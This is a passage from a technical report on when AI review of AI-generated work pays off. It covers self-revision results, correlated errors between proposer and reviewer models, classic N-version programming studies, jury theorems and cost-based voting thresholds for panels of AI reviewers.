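Revision can be harmless even when most revised answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated hard competition problems, 84% of changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that majority voting among the copies explains most of that gain. But debate lowered a very small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 42% to 33%.

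The study also reports that under 2% of all changes replaced a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. GPT-4.1 changed about 22% of its answers to graduate-level science questions when it reviewed them, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Accuracy fell by two points, which implies that roughly two in five changes replaced a correct answer. If nearly all the changes had started from wrong answers, accuracy would have risen by about seven points. Reviews therefore probably replace correct answers much more often than the study suggests.

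Newer models may have little to gain from rereading their work. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a second pass lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.78% to 96.36% and GPT-5.2's from 84.21% to 83.14%. These drops are close to the normal variation between runs, so they are better evidence that the second pass didn't help than that it did harm.

### When correct critiques go unused

Even an accurate reviewer doesn't help if the proposer ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising review on 4,181 olympiad problems, using copies of the model gpt-oss-120b. In the first, a planner, a proposer and a reviewer worked in sequence, and the proposer received the reviewer's comments as separate advice. In the second, three equal participants discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. Both teams had up to three attempts, and an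 evaluator with access to the correct answers judged each submission.

| | Separate reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that were right | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Correct critiques that changed the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct rejections that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers that survived a mistaken rejection | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Problems solved | 85.2% | 89.2% |
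| Tokens per problem | 400,351 | 616,499 |
| Evaluator calls per problem | 2.19 | 1.35 |

The separate reviewer was right more often when it objected, but the proposer usually kept its answer. In one case, the team submitted the old answer even though the reviewer had supplied a replacement. The same tendency made the proposer better at resisting mistaken objections.

Requiring the proposer to acknowledge each critique lowered the share of problems solved to 82.5%. The proposer could write the acknowledgement without changing its answer. Placing the critique directly in the proposer's working material raised the share to 86.3%. But the proposer still left more wrong answers unchanged than in the original design, so it isn't clear that better use of critiques caused the improvement.

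In a smaller test with Gemma 3 models, the group again acted on more of the correct critiques than the team with a separate reviewer (74.2% versus 9.2%), but that team solved more problems (65.6% versus 58.7%). A proposer that accepts criticism readily will also accept bad criticism, so organisations should measure how it responds to both good and bad criticism.

Yang and colleagues compare the designs by their cost per solved problem:

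(T + λE)/S

Here T is the number of tokens used per problem, E the number of evaluator calls per problem, λ the number of tokens one call counts as, and S the share of problems solved. Group discussion is more efficient than the separate reviewer when λ is above about 210,000 tokens, because the group needs fewer calls. But one model working alone, with up to three attempts and feedback from the evaluator, solved 78.8% of problems with 48,123 tokens and 1.69 calls per problem. It is more efficient than the separate reviewer at any λ, and more efficient than the group until λ reaches about a million tokens.

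This measure treats an unsolved problem as a missed opportunity, with no further cost. For work where a wrong answer causes damage, they add a penalty, which corresponds to L:

T + λE + L(1 − S)

If evaluator calls are free, both forms of review beat the single model once a wrong final answer does damage worth more than about 5.5 million tokens, which is only $5.50 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. Review can therefore cost much less than the damage it prevents, even when its cost per solved problem looks high.

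### Whether to revise or start again

The money spent on a critique and a revision could instead pay for another independent attempt. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared revision, at equal cost, with asking the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. It used small Qwen models on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests.

Repeated attempts scored higher than methods that made the model criticise and rewrite its own answer. With the largest model tested, the difference was 3.6 to 10.1 points for the same number of tokens. One popular method, Reflexion, revises an answer only if the model labels it wrong. The smallest model labelled every answer right, so it never revised anything. An organisation that measured only final accuracy wouldn't have noticed that its review step had stopped working.

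These results apply to small models without an outside reviewer, and to questions with short answers that a program can count. Two correct software changes are rarely identical, so a firm can't choose the most common one. A detailed critique may also be more useful when the proposer keeps making the same mistake, since new attempts would repeat it.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Its method uses a reviewer's findings to write new candidates instead of only choosing among the existing ones. On programming problems where all five original drafts were wrong, the method found a correct solution in 15.38% of cases with a Gemma model and 3.26% with a Qwen model. Across all tests, it did better than choosing among the original drafts in nine of 16 comparisons and worse in three.

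A system can also combine revision with repeated attempts, though this takes more computation. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes a method in which a model criticises and corrects each of several attempts before a majority vote. A mistaken critique can still spoil a correct attempt, but the vote can still produce the right answer as long as most of the other attempts remain correct.

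## When the reviewer makes the proposer's mistakes

d covers only the proposer's own errors, so a firm that measures it on other errors, such as bugs from an old human-written project, may get a figure that is far too high. Suppose the billing firm's AI reviewer catches 80% of those older bugs but only 30% of the ones its coding agent makes. For the agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the saving from review falls from $61.50 per change to $14, and the break-even error rate rises from 0.98% to about 2.6%. Reviewing an agent that is wrong 2% of the time would lose the firm $3.40 per change, although the 80% figure would make it seem well worth doing.

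*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models AI reviewers by giving each error its own chance of getting past the reviewer. A reviewer that is excellent at catching random errors may still approve many of the errors its own proposer tends to make. The paper therefore rules out using synthetic errors or other people's errors to measure these chances.

### Why mistakes overlap without any contact

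A proposer and a reviewer can fail on the same tasks even if they never communicate and were trained differently, because a task that is hard to do is often hard to check.

Suppose half of the billing firm's changes are easy and half are hard, with the following rates.

| | Agent is wrong | Reviewer misses an error | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy changes | 1% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Hard changes | 9% | 36% | 3.24% |
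| **All changes** | **5%** | **20%** | **1.64%** |

Within each half, the agent and the reviewer fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates gives the rate at which both fail. Across all changes, multiplying 5% by 20% gives 1%, but both fail on 1.64%. The true rate is higher because nine in ten of the agent's errors are in hard changes, where the reviewer is most likely to miss them.

The same reasoning works for any number of cases. Let q(x) be the chance that the agent gets case x wrong and m(x) the chance that the reviewer would miss an error in it, with averages q and m. Each chance equals its average plus a deviation. When we multiply the two and average over all cases, the terms with a single deviation cancel out, which leaves

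P(both fail) = qm + Cov(q(x), m(x))

The covariance is the average of (q(x) − q)(m(x) − m). It is positive if the cases that are hard for the agent tend to be hard for the reviewer too. In the example, the agent's rate is always 4 percentage points above or below its average, and the reviewer's is always 16 points from its own in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.04 × 0.16 = 0.64%.

Dividing by q gives the detection rate that belongs in the break-even formula:

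d = (1 − m) − Cov(q(x), m(x))/q

A firm that planted bugs evenly across its changes would measure a catch rate of 1 − m, or 80%. The catch rate on the agent's own errors is 67.2%, so review saves $49.34 per change instead of $61.50.

This result comes from research on redundant software, in which several programs do the same job in case one fails. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined drawing programs at random from all those a population of programmers might write, and considered the share that would fail on each input. If two programs come from the same population, q(x) and m(x) are the same function and the covariance becomes its variance, which can't be negative. They proved that the programs fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

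*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. What is hard with one method may be easy with another, so the covariance can be negative. Suppose the billing reviewer missed 36% of errors in easy changes and 4% in hard ones. It would still miss 20% on average, but the agent and the reviewer would both fail on only 0.36% of changes, and d would be 92.8%. A firm choosing between reviewers should therefore care most about how they perform on the changes its agent most often gets wrong.

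In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same mathematics to methods of finding faults in a single program. They thought it more plausible that a firm could gain from deliberately varying these methods than from deliberately varying how it writes several versions of a program.

They also point out that a method can be good at finding faults but do little to make a program reliable, if the faults it finds rarely cause trouble. Similarly, a reviewer that catches most errors saves less if it tends to miss the expensive ones. Suppose three-quarters of the agent's errors cost $500 each and the rest cost $6,500 each, for an average of $2,000. If the reviewer catches 90% of the cheap errors and 50% of the expensive ones, d is still 80%, but review saves $39 per change instead of $61.50.

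### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer with N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the final output is chosen by a vote among the versions' outputs. The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

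Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already handled several million cases.

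Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' mathematics. They doubt that the specification was at fault, since an earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities. Attending the same university doesn't explain the overlap either, because the common faults they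 had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities.

The same data show how useful a check can be even when its mistakes overlap with the proposer's. An average program failed on about 702 tests in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. That is about 36 times as often as if their failures were independent, but a second program would still have been right in about 98% of the cases where the first one failed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, which similarly concluded that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated.

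Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs, since it comes from one small problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

### Stronger proposers make less visible errors

If problem difficulty explained all the overlap between AI systems' errors, reviewers would miss more errors on harder problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern using 15 models, each acting as both proposer and reviewer on 12 sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The study measured difficulty by how often the models solved a problem.

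They found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that reviewers caught. However, reviewers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, which raises f. Detection depended more on the proposer's strength, with reviewers catching a smaller share of the errors made by stronger proposers.

The covariance formula still holds, because it allows for any differences between cases. But a firm probably can't estimate the overlap just by sorting its tasks into easy and hard. The firm also needs to measure d again whenever it changes its agent. Suppose the billing firm switches to a new agent that is wrong 2% of the time instead of 5%. Review would save $15.60 per change if the reviewer still caught 80% of errors, but only $4.20 if it caught 50%.

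A weaker proposer can gain more from review than a stronger one. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the accuracy gap between a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion shrank by 75.7%. A firm choosing between two agents should compare them after review, since review may remove much of the cheaper one's disadvantage.

### Checking one's own work, a relative's or a stranger's

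Lu and colleagues examined how the relationship between proposer and reviewer affects the value of review. Their study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to graduate-level science. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the accuracy of the approved answers minus the proposer's accuracy without review. In this report's notation, it is

(1 − q)(1 − f) / ((1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − d)) − (1 − q)

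For the billing agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the gain is 3.8 percentage points if d is 80% and 1.1 points if d is 30%.

The gain from review was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked another model in its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. In the two Qwen families where models could be compared before and after reasoning training, the training made self-review less useful and cross-family review more useful.

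Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the models' solutions were. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists for 132 pairs of different models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer approved. For pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. These results fit the idea that models trust reasoning that resembles their own, but don't prove it. Strong models may write similar solutions because they are often right, and Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' errors are harder to catch anyway.

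Self-review may also add little because the model has already checked its work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which gained more from reviewing themselves. If a model has already removed the errors it can see, those left for a second review are mostly ones it can't. This lowers d, as a model's bias towards its own reasoning does, so the effect on the firm is the same.

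Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic puzzles than in questions of fact. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid without knowing how to solve the puzzle, but checking a factual answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it. A reviewer that lacks this knowledge needs a source to consult.

These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the differences may be larger or smaller for the leading models of late 2026. A reviewer from a different family also doesn't always catch more errors. In Tanveer's experiment, self-review caught more wrong answers than the reviewer from another family, though it also rejected far more correct ones.

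### Does a second model help?

A firm that can afford two reviews per proposal could use the same model twice or two different models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options in 900 review sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and then inserted five errors into each. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

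The table shows how many planted errors each pair of reviews found when the reviewers saw only the finished work. One GPT-5.4 session failed, so the last two rows leave out the work it was reviewing.

| Pair of reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 works | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

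The mixed pair did significantly better than two Claude reviews, but not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, and the experiment can't separate that from the benefit of using a different model from the proposer. The smaller Gemini model, which was also different from Claude, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

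The two models found partly different errors. Together they found 85, only 35 of which both models caught. But if their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96, so even models from different companies missed the same errors somewhat more often than chance would predict.

The results also varied by type of work. Claude scored higher than the other models on its own code but lower than all of them on the tutorials. Song offers possible reasons but didn't test them.

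The exact figures are uncertain. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three rounds of review, and the table uses results from the upper end of that range. Over all the rounds, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of errors, and Claude-only pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. A program identified the errors found in each review, partly by looking for keywords from Korean-language records. Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-round reviews in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Song also had no raw output for the Claude reviews.

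A larger problem for measuring d is that Claude inserted these errors on purpose, so they aren't necessarily mistakes that it would make or overlook. Song also looked at existing reviews of real mistakes by GPT-4 and Llama 2, in a public collection called ReaLMistake. In those reviews, adding a second review by a different model found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than adding one by the same model, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The models were from early 2024 and the setting was different, so this neither confirms nor contradicts the main result.

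### A fresh start, another model or an outside reference

The easiest remedy is to open a new session, so that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the proposal and may be less inclined to defend it. In Song's experiment, this raised Claude's score, which combines errors found with false alarms avoided, only from 27.1% to 28.6%. That difference wasn't statistically significant. The reviewers in new sessions also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new session.

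*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a new session isn't enough. Six models answered questions about medical images, then each judged wrong answers from all six in a new session, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's errors were, reviewers were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The reviewers never saw the conversations that produced the answers, so those conversations can't have caused this.

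Using another model addresses that problem but can create new false alarms. Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist. The classification relied on keywords and nobody checked it, but a firm that switches reviewers should still remeasure both f and d.

Zietsman (2026) argues that neither remedy goes far enough. A reviewer that sees only the code can judge whether it looks sensible, but not whether it does what the firm wanted. Two models with different training can still both lack information about the firm's rules. Zietsman would therefore start from an *executable specification*, a set of examples of the required behaviour that a computer can run as tests. AI reviewers would mainly check what tests can't cover, such as whether a change fits the design of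 the wider system.

Small experiments support part of this argument. Without a specification, Claude found five out of five textbook bugs, including a mistake in the leap-year rule. Zietsman then gave four AI tools code that broke specialised industry rules, and ran each review five times. The table shows how many times each tool found the bug.

| Rule broken | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
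|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No tool detected that the medical code broke a rule about which diagnosis can come first, so a second or third model would not have helped. The fuel-reserve bug is better evidence for using different models, because Claude's output presented the wrong values as the official ones in all five runs, while Gemini flagged the mistake every time.

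The experiments show that an AI reviewer can't be relied on to supply a rule it has never learned. The tests caught all five bugs, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. A firm writing tests in advance would miss some, so the experiments don't show that tests catch more errors than reviewers do in ordinary use.

The rule may not have to be executable. In one experiment, Zietsman had to remove descriptions of the correct rules from the code because Claude could compare the code with them. Giving the reviewer the firm's rules in plain language might therefore raise d at little cost. It might also raise f. In research by Jin and Chen that Zietsman cites, AI reviewers often rejected correct code when comparing it with written requirements.

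A specification can also be wrong, and then the wrong behaviour will pass the tests every time. The risk is greater if an AI writes the specification too. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had AI models translate requirements into formal specifications and examined pairs of specifications that were both wrong. When both were in the same formal language, 25.2% of these pairs contained the same mistake on one set of programming problems and 10.1% on another. When they were in languages chosen to be different, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Using different languages helped, but some mistakes remained because they came from how the models interpreted the requirement.

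### A simple checker that may be perfect

If an outside check is simple enough, a firm can also put an upper limit on escaped errors without knowing the covariance, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

Littlewood and Rushby started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults. They call such a system "possibly perfect" and ask how likely it is to be imperfect instead of how often it fails.

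Let p be the chance that the checker has any flaw that could let a relevant error through. If it has none, no such error escapes. If it has one, assume the worst, that it misses every error the proposer makes. Whether the checker has a flaw was settled before the proposal arrived, so it has no bearing on whether this particular proposal is bad. The chance of an escaped error is therefore at most

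q × p

The argument needs no covariance term because it already assumes that a flawed checker fails whenever the system it checks fails. For example, if the main shutdown system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of having a design fault, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

The billing firm could use a small program that adds up each invoice and blocks it if the total is wrong. If 1% of the agent's changes would produce wrong totals and there is a 10% chance that the program is flawed, the chance that a change lets wrong totals through is at most 0.1%. This figure is an average. Most likely no wrong totals will ever get through, but there is a 10% chance that many will. If even one does, the program is flawed, and the firm can't use the formula again until it replaces the program.

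The argument makes several demands on the checker and on the firm:

- **The checker must test for the right thing.** A proof that a program meets its specification is no help if the specification is wrong.
- **The checker must be able to stop the error by itself.** The limit no longer holds if a manager can overrule it.
- **Doubts about the two systems must be separate.** If the agent has misread a requirement, the firm should ask whether the checker's author misread it too.

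To allow for shared causes, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the chance that something like a misread requirement defeats both systems. The limit becomes roughly C + qp. They suggest that one in 100,000 could be a cautious value for C in a critical system with very few shared parts. An ordinary firm would have to assume a much higher value. If C is 0.5%, the limit for the invoice checker rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and shared causes account for most of it. The wrong answer key in Ahuja's study was a shared cause that defeated two programs with no code in common.

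The limit also covers only the errors that the checker looks for. It ignores false rejections, so a program that blocked every invoice would meet it. Littlewood and Rushby analyse needless shutdowns separately because adding a second system that can stop the reactor may make them more common.

An AI reviewer can't serve as the possibly perfect checker, because nobody could credibly claim that it will never miss an error. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, is a better candidate. For errors that no such program can check, the firm still has to measure how many of its own agent's mistakes the reviewer catches.

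## Whether to add more reviewers

A firm whose reviewer misses too many errors can add a second reviewer. It then needs a rule for when the two disagree, and that rule determines whether the firm approves fewer bad proposals or rejects fewer good ones.

### Both approvals or either one

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising people who judge investment projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, so an inventor rejected by one company can still be accepted by another. The table applies the paper's formulas to two billing reviewers who each catch 80% of bad changes and reject 10% of good ones, and whose mistakes are independent.

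| Rule | Good changes rejected | Bad changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | f = 10% | 1 − d = 20% |
| Both must approve | 1 − (1 − f)² = 19% | (1 − d)² = 4% |
| Either may approve | f² = 1% | 1 − d² = 36% |

The two-reviewer rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree. Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, therefore reduce the choice between them to whether a disputed project is worth accepting. With the costs used here, the firm should require both approvals if

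qd(1 − d)(L − R) > (1 − q)f(1 − f)F

With the agent that is wrong 5% of the time, about 8.6% of disputed changes are bad. Accepting a disputed change costs the firm $163 on average and rejecting it costs $91, so the firm should require both approvals. With the agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time, accepting costs $17 and rejecting costs $99, so one approval should be enough.

### What the second reviewer has to catch

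If both reviewers must approve a change, the second needs to read only what the first approved. The same break-even rule applies to the second reviewer, with the error rate among approved changes in place of q. For the agent that is wrong 5% of the time, that rate is 1.16%. The reviewer's break-even rate is 0.98%, so a second reviewer of the same quality should be narrowly worth its cost.

The second set of reviews costs $4.33 per change, and the extra false rejections cost $8.55. Catching every error that the first reviewer missed would save $19. The second reviewer therefore has to catch about 68% of those errors (12.88/19) to break even. If it catches 80%, it saves the firm $2.33 per change. A third reviewer with the same rates would lose the firm $8.51, because only 0.26% of the changes that pass two reviewers are bad.

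The second reviewer could instead read only the changes the first rejected, and approve the good ones. Or the firm could have two reviewers read every change and add a third when they disagree, which amounts to a two-of-three rule. The table shows which of these arrangements is cheapest, still assuming the reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Agent's error rate | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
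| Below 0.54% | No review |
| 0.54% to 1.5% | Two reviewers, either may approve |
| 1.5% to 10.4% | Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Above 10.4% | Two reviewers, both must approve |

A single reviewer is never the cheapest choice in this example. At a 5% error rate, the tie-breaking arrangement costs $28.48 per change, compared with $38.50 for one reviewer. Asking for a second opinion on rejections also makes review worthwhile for agents that make fewer errors, because it lowers the break-even error rate from 0.98% to 0.54%.

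### How many reviewers and how many approvals

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. A committee of n accepts a project if at least k members approve it. If the members judge independently, the chance of acceptance follows the formula Watts and Sokol used for votes on AI drafts, except that a failed vote doesn't lead to a new draft.

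The economists proved that a committee should require more approvals when more of the projects it reviews are bad, or when bad projects do more damage. A larger committee should also require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. If members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, the requirement should rise by one for every two new members.

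A simple majority is the best rule when reviewers are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one, and the average project, accepted without review, would break even. A committee should require more than a simple majority if reviewers are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one and the average project would lose money.

When each committee member costs more, the best committee has fewer members and requires fewer approvals, but the number of members falls by more than the number of required approvals. Reviewing in sequence saves money because a project that one reviewer rejects never reaches the later ones. If each of the n reviewers in a hierarchy approves a project with probability a, the project gets (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a) reviews on average. With two billing reviewers, that is 1.9 reviews for a good change and 1.2 for a bad one. But a sequence takes longer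 than a committee whose members all review at once.

These results treat each reviewer's accuracy as fixed, even though people may check less carefully when they know that someone else will check too.

### The jury theorem and its condition

Sah and Stiglitz note that enough reviewers, suitably arranged, could make perfect decisions, and that only the cost prevents it. The Marquis de Condorcet published a similar theorem about majority votes in 1785. If voters make mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and the chance approaches 100%. Nine voters who are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority decision 98% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

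Reviewers are independent here if, once we know whether a change is good or bad, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. This fails when all the reviewers find the same changes hard to judge.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say the premise of voter independence is "notoriously violated". They prove a replacement theorem in which larger groups do better than smaller ones but can still be wrong, however large they get. In other jury theorems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the best group has a limited and possibly small number of members. A firm therefore needs to know how strongly its own reviewers' mistakes overlap.

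### A model of reviewers who share mistakes

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine Sah and Stiglitz's committees with overlapping mistakes. In their model, each reviewer gives a proposal a hidden score

Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

and approves it if the score is below a cut-off. W is the same for every reviewer. It might reflect how convincing a faulty change looks to any AI model. ε is different for each reviewer, and both are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ determines how much the shared part matters. At ρ = 0 the reviewers are independent, and at ρ = 1 equally accurate reviewers always agree. Good and bad proposals can have different values of ρ.

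The cut-off determines how often a reviewer approves each kind of proposal, so the firm can choose a cut-off that matches the measured d and f. Adding reviewers averages out ε but not W, because W pushes all reviewers in the same direction.

The next table gives the billing firm's cost per change with the agent that is wrong 5% of the time. The last column uses a correlation of 0.6 for both good and bad changes, close to the average that Li and Hai measured between AI models from different families.

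| Arrangement | Independent reviewers | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | $38.50 | $38.50 |
| Both must approve | $36.18 | $39.05 |
| Either may approve | $45.83 | $42.95 |
| A third settles disagreements | $28.48 | $38.76 |

When reviewers' mistakes are correlated, the firm does best with only one reviewer. The second reviewer catches 80% of all the agent's errors, but only about 50% of those the first missed. The tie-breaking arrangement accepts 17% of bad changes, compared with 10.4% if the reviewers were independent and 20% with a single reviewer.

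More reviewers can't remove the shared mistakes. If each reviewer is right with probability a, the error rate of a majority vote falls towards

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ)

as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.6, an unlimited panel would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one reviewer. For the billing firm, even an unlimited majority panel would reduce the cost of mistakes and repairs by only $10.67 per change compared with one reviewer. At $5 a review, the firm could never justify more than two extra reviews per change.

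### Setting the threshold by cost

Li and Hai choose the number of approvals by comparing the two kinds of mistake. They minimise

(share of good proposals rejected) + κ × (share of bad proposals accepted)

where κ is the cost-weighted odds of a bad proposal:

κ = qL/((1 − q)F)

If repairs are expensive, L − R should replace L. For the billing firm, κ is about 1.05 with the weaker agent and 0.10 with the better one. A higher κ never calls for a more lenient rule, whatever the correlation.

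Suppose an escaped error cost $20,000 instead of $2,000, so that κ was above 10. With a correlation of 0.6, mistakes and repairs would cost $213.50 per change with one reviewer and $181 with a majority of three. Requiring all three to approve would reduce the cost to $88. The firm would gain much more by switching from majority to unanimous approval than by going from one reviewer to a majority of three.

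Li and Hai tested their model on 174,384 votes from 28 AI models. Each AI model voted four times on whether to approve or reject each of 1,557 items, which were factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half the items, chose a threshold for each panel, and measured the loss on the other half. They averaged the results over values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

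| How the panel chose its threshold | Average loss (scaled) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, treating the reviewers as independent | 52.50 |
| By cost, allowing for correlation | 50.77 |

The full method reduced the loss by 15.7%, and about four-fifths of that reduction came from setting the threshold by cost. A firm that knows its costs and its reviewers' error rates can therefore get most of the benefit without estimating correlations. Ignoring correlations still changed the threshold in 41% of cases.

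Asking the same model again added almost nothing. The median correlation between repeated answers from one model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers lowered the loss by only 0.001, on a scale where approving everything scores κ. Across open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 for good items and 0.60 for bad ones. After controlling for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs.

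In the same study, panels of 25 models had 11% to 21% lower losses than panels of 3 on three of the tasks, before counting the cost of 22 more reviews, but 3% higher losses in mathematics. Many of the smaller models performed close to chance in mathematics, which probably explains why adding more of them didn't help.

These votes were one-word answers without reasoning, so they may overstate the correlation between reviewers that reason first. When 11 of the open models reasoned before answering, their estimated correlation on bad items fell in all four tasks, though the drop in mathematics could be chance. Eight leading models showed no clear change on the two tasks where Li and Hai could compare them. The estimates are also rough, because a model that approves nearly everything gives little evidence about which errors it shares with others.

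### Nine reviewers and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, summarises the overlap in a single number. Suppose k reviewers are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is φ. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if they were independent, a relationship that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also uses to explain why large panels can fail. Dividing k by this factor gives the number of *effective votes*:

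effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five models. Adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

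The two studies found similar amounts of overlap, although Kohli's correlation is much lower than the 0.6 in Li and Hai's study. Kohli's is between the reviewers' own errors, and the 0.6 is between their hidden scores. For reviewers who each miss 20% of the errors in proposals, a correlation of 0.6 between scores produces a correlation of about 0.37 between the reviewers' own errors.

Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two answers. The table compares the panel with its best member and with a prediction of how independent reviewers would perform, given that some questions are harder than others.

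| Test | Best single model | Majority of nine | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel never did meaningfully better than its best member, although it used about nine times as many reviews. On the first set, removing any one of six models would have made the panel more accurate. Giving more weight to the more accurate models barely helped. Asking the models to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, the opposite of what one would expect from Li and Hai's open models.

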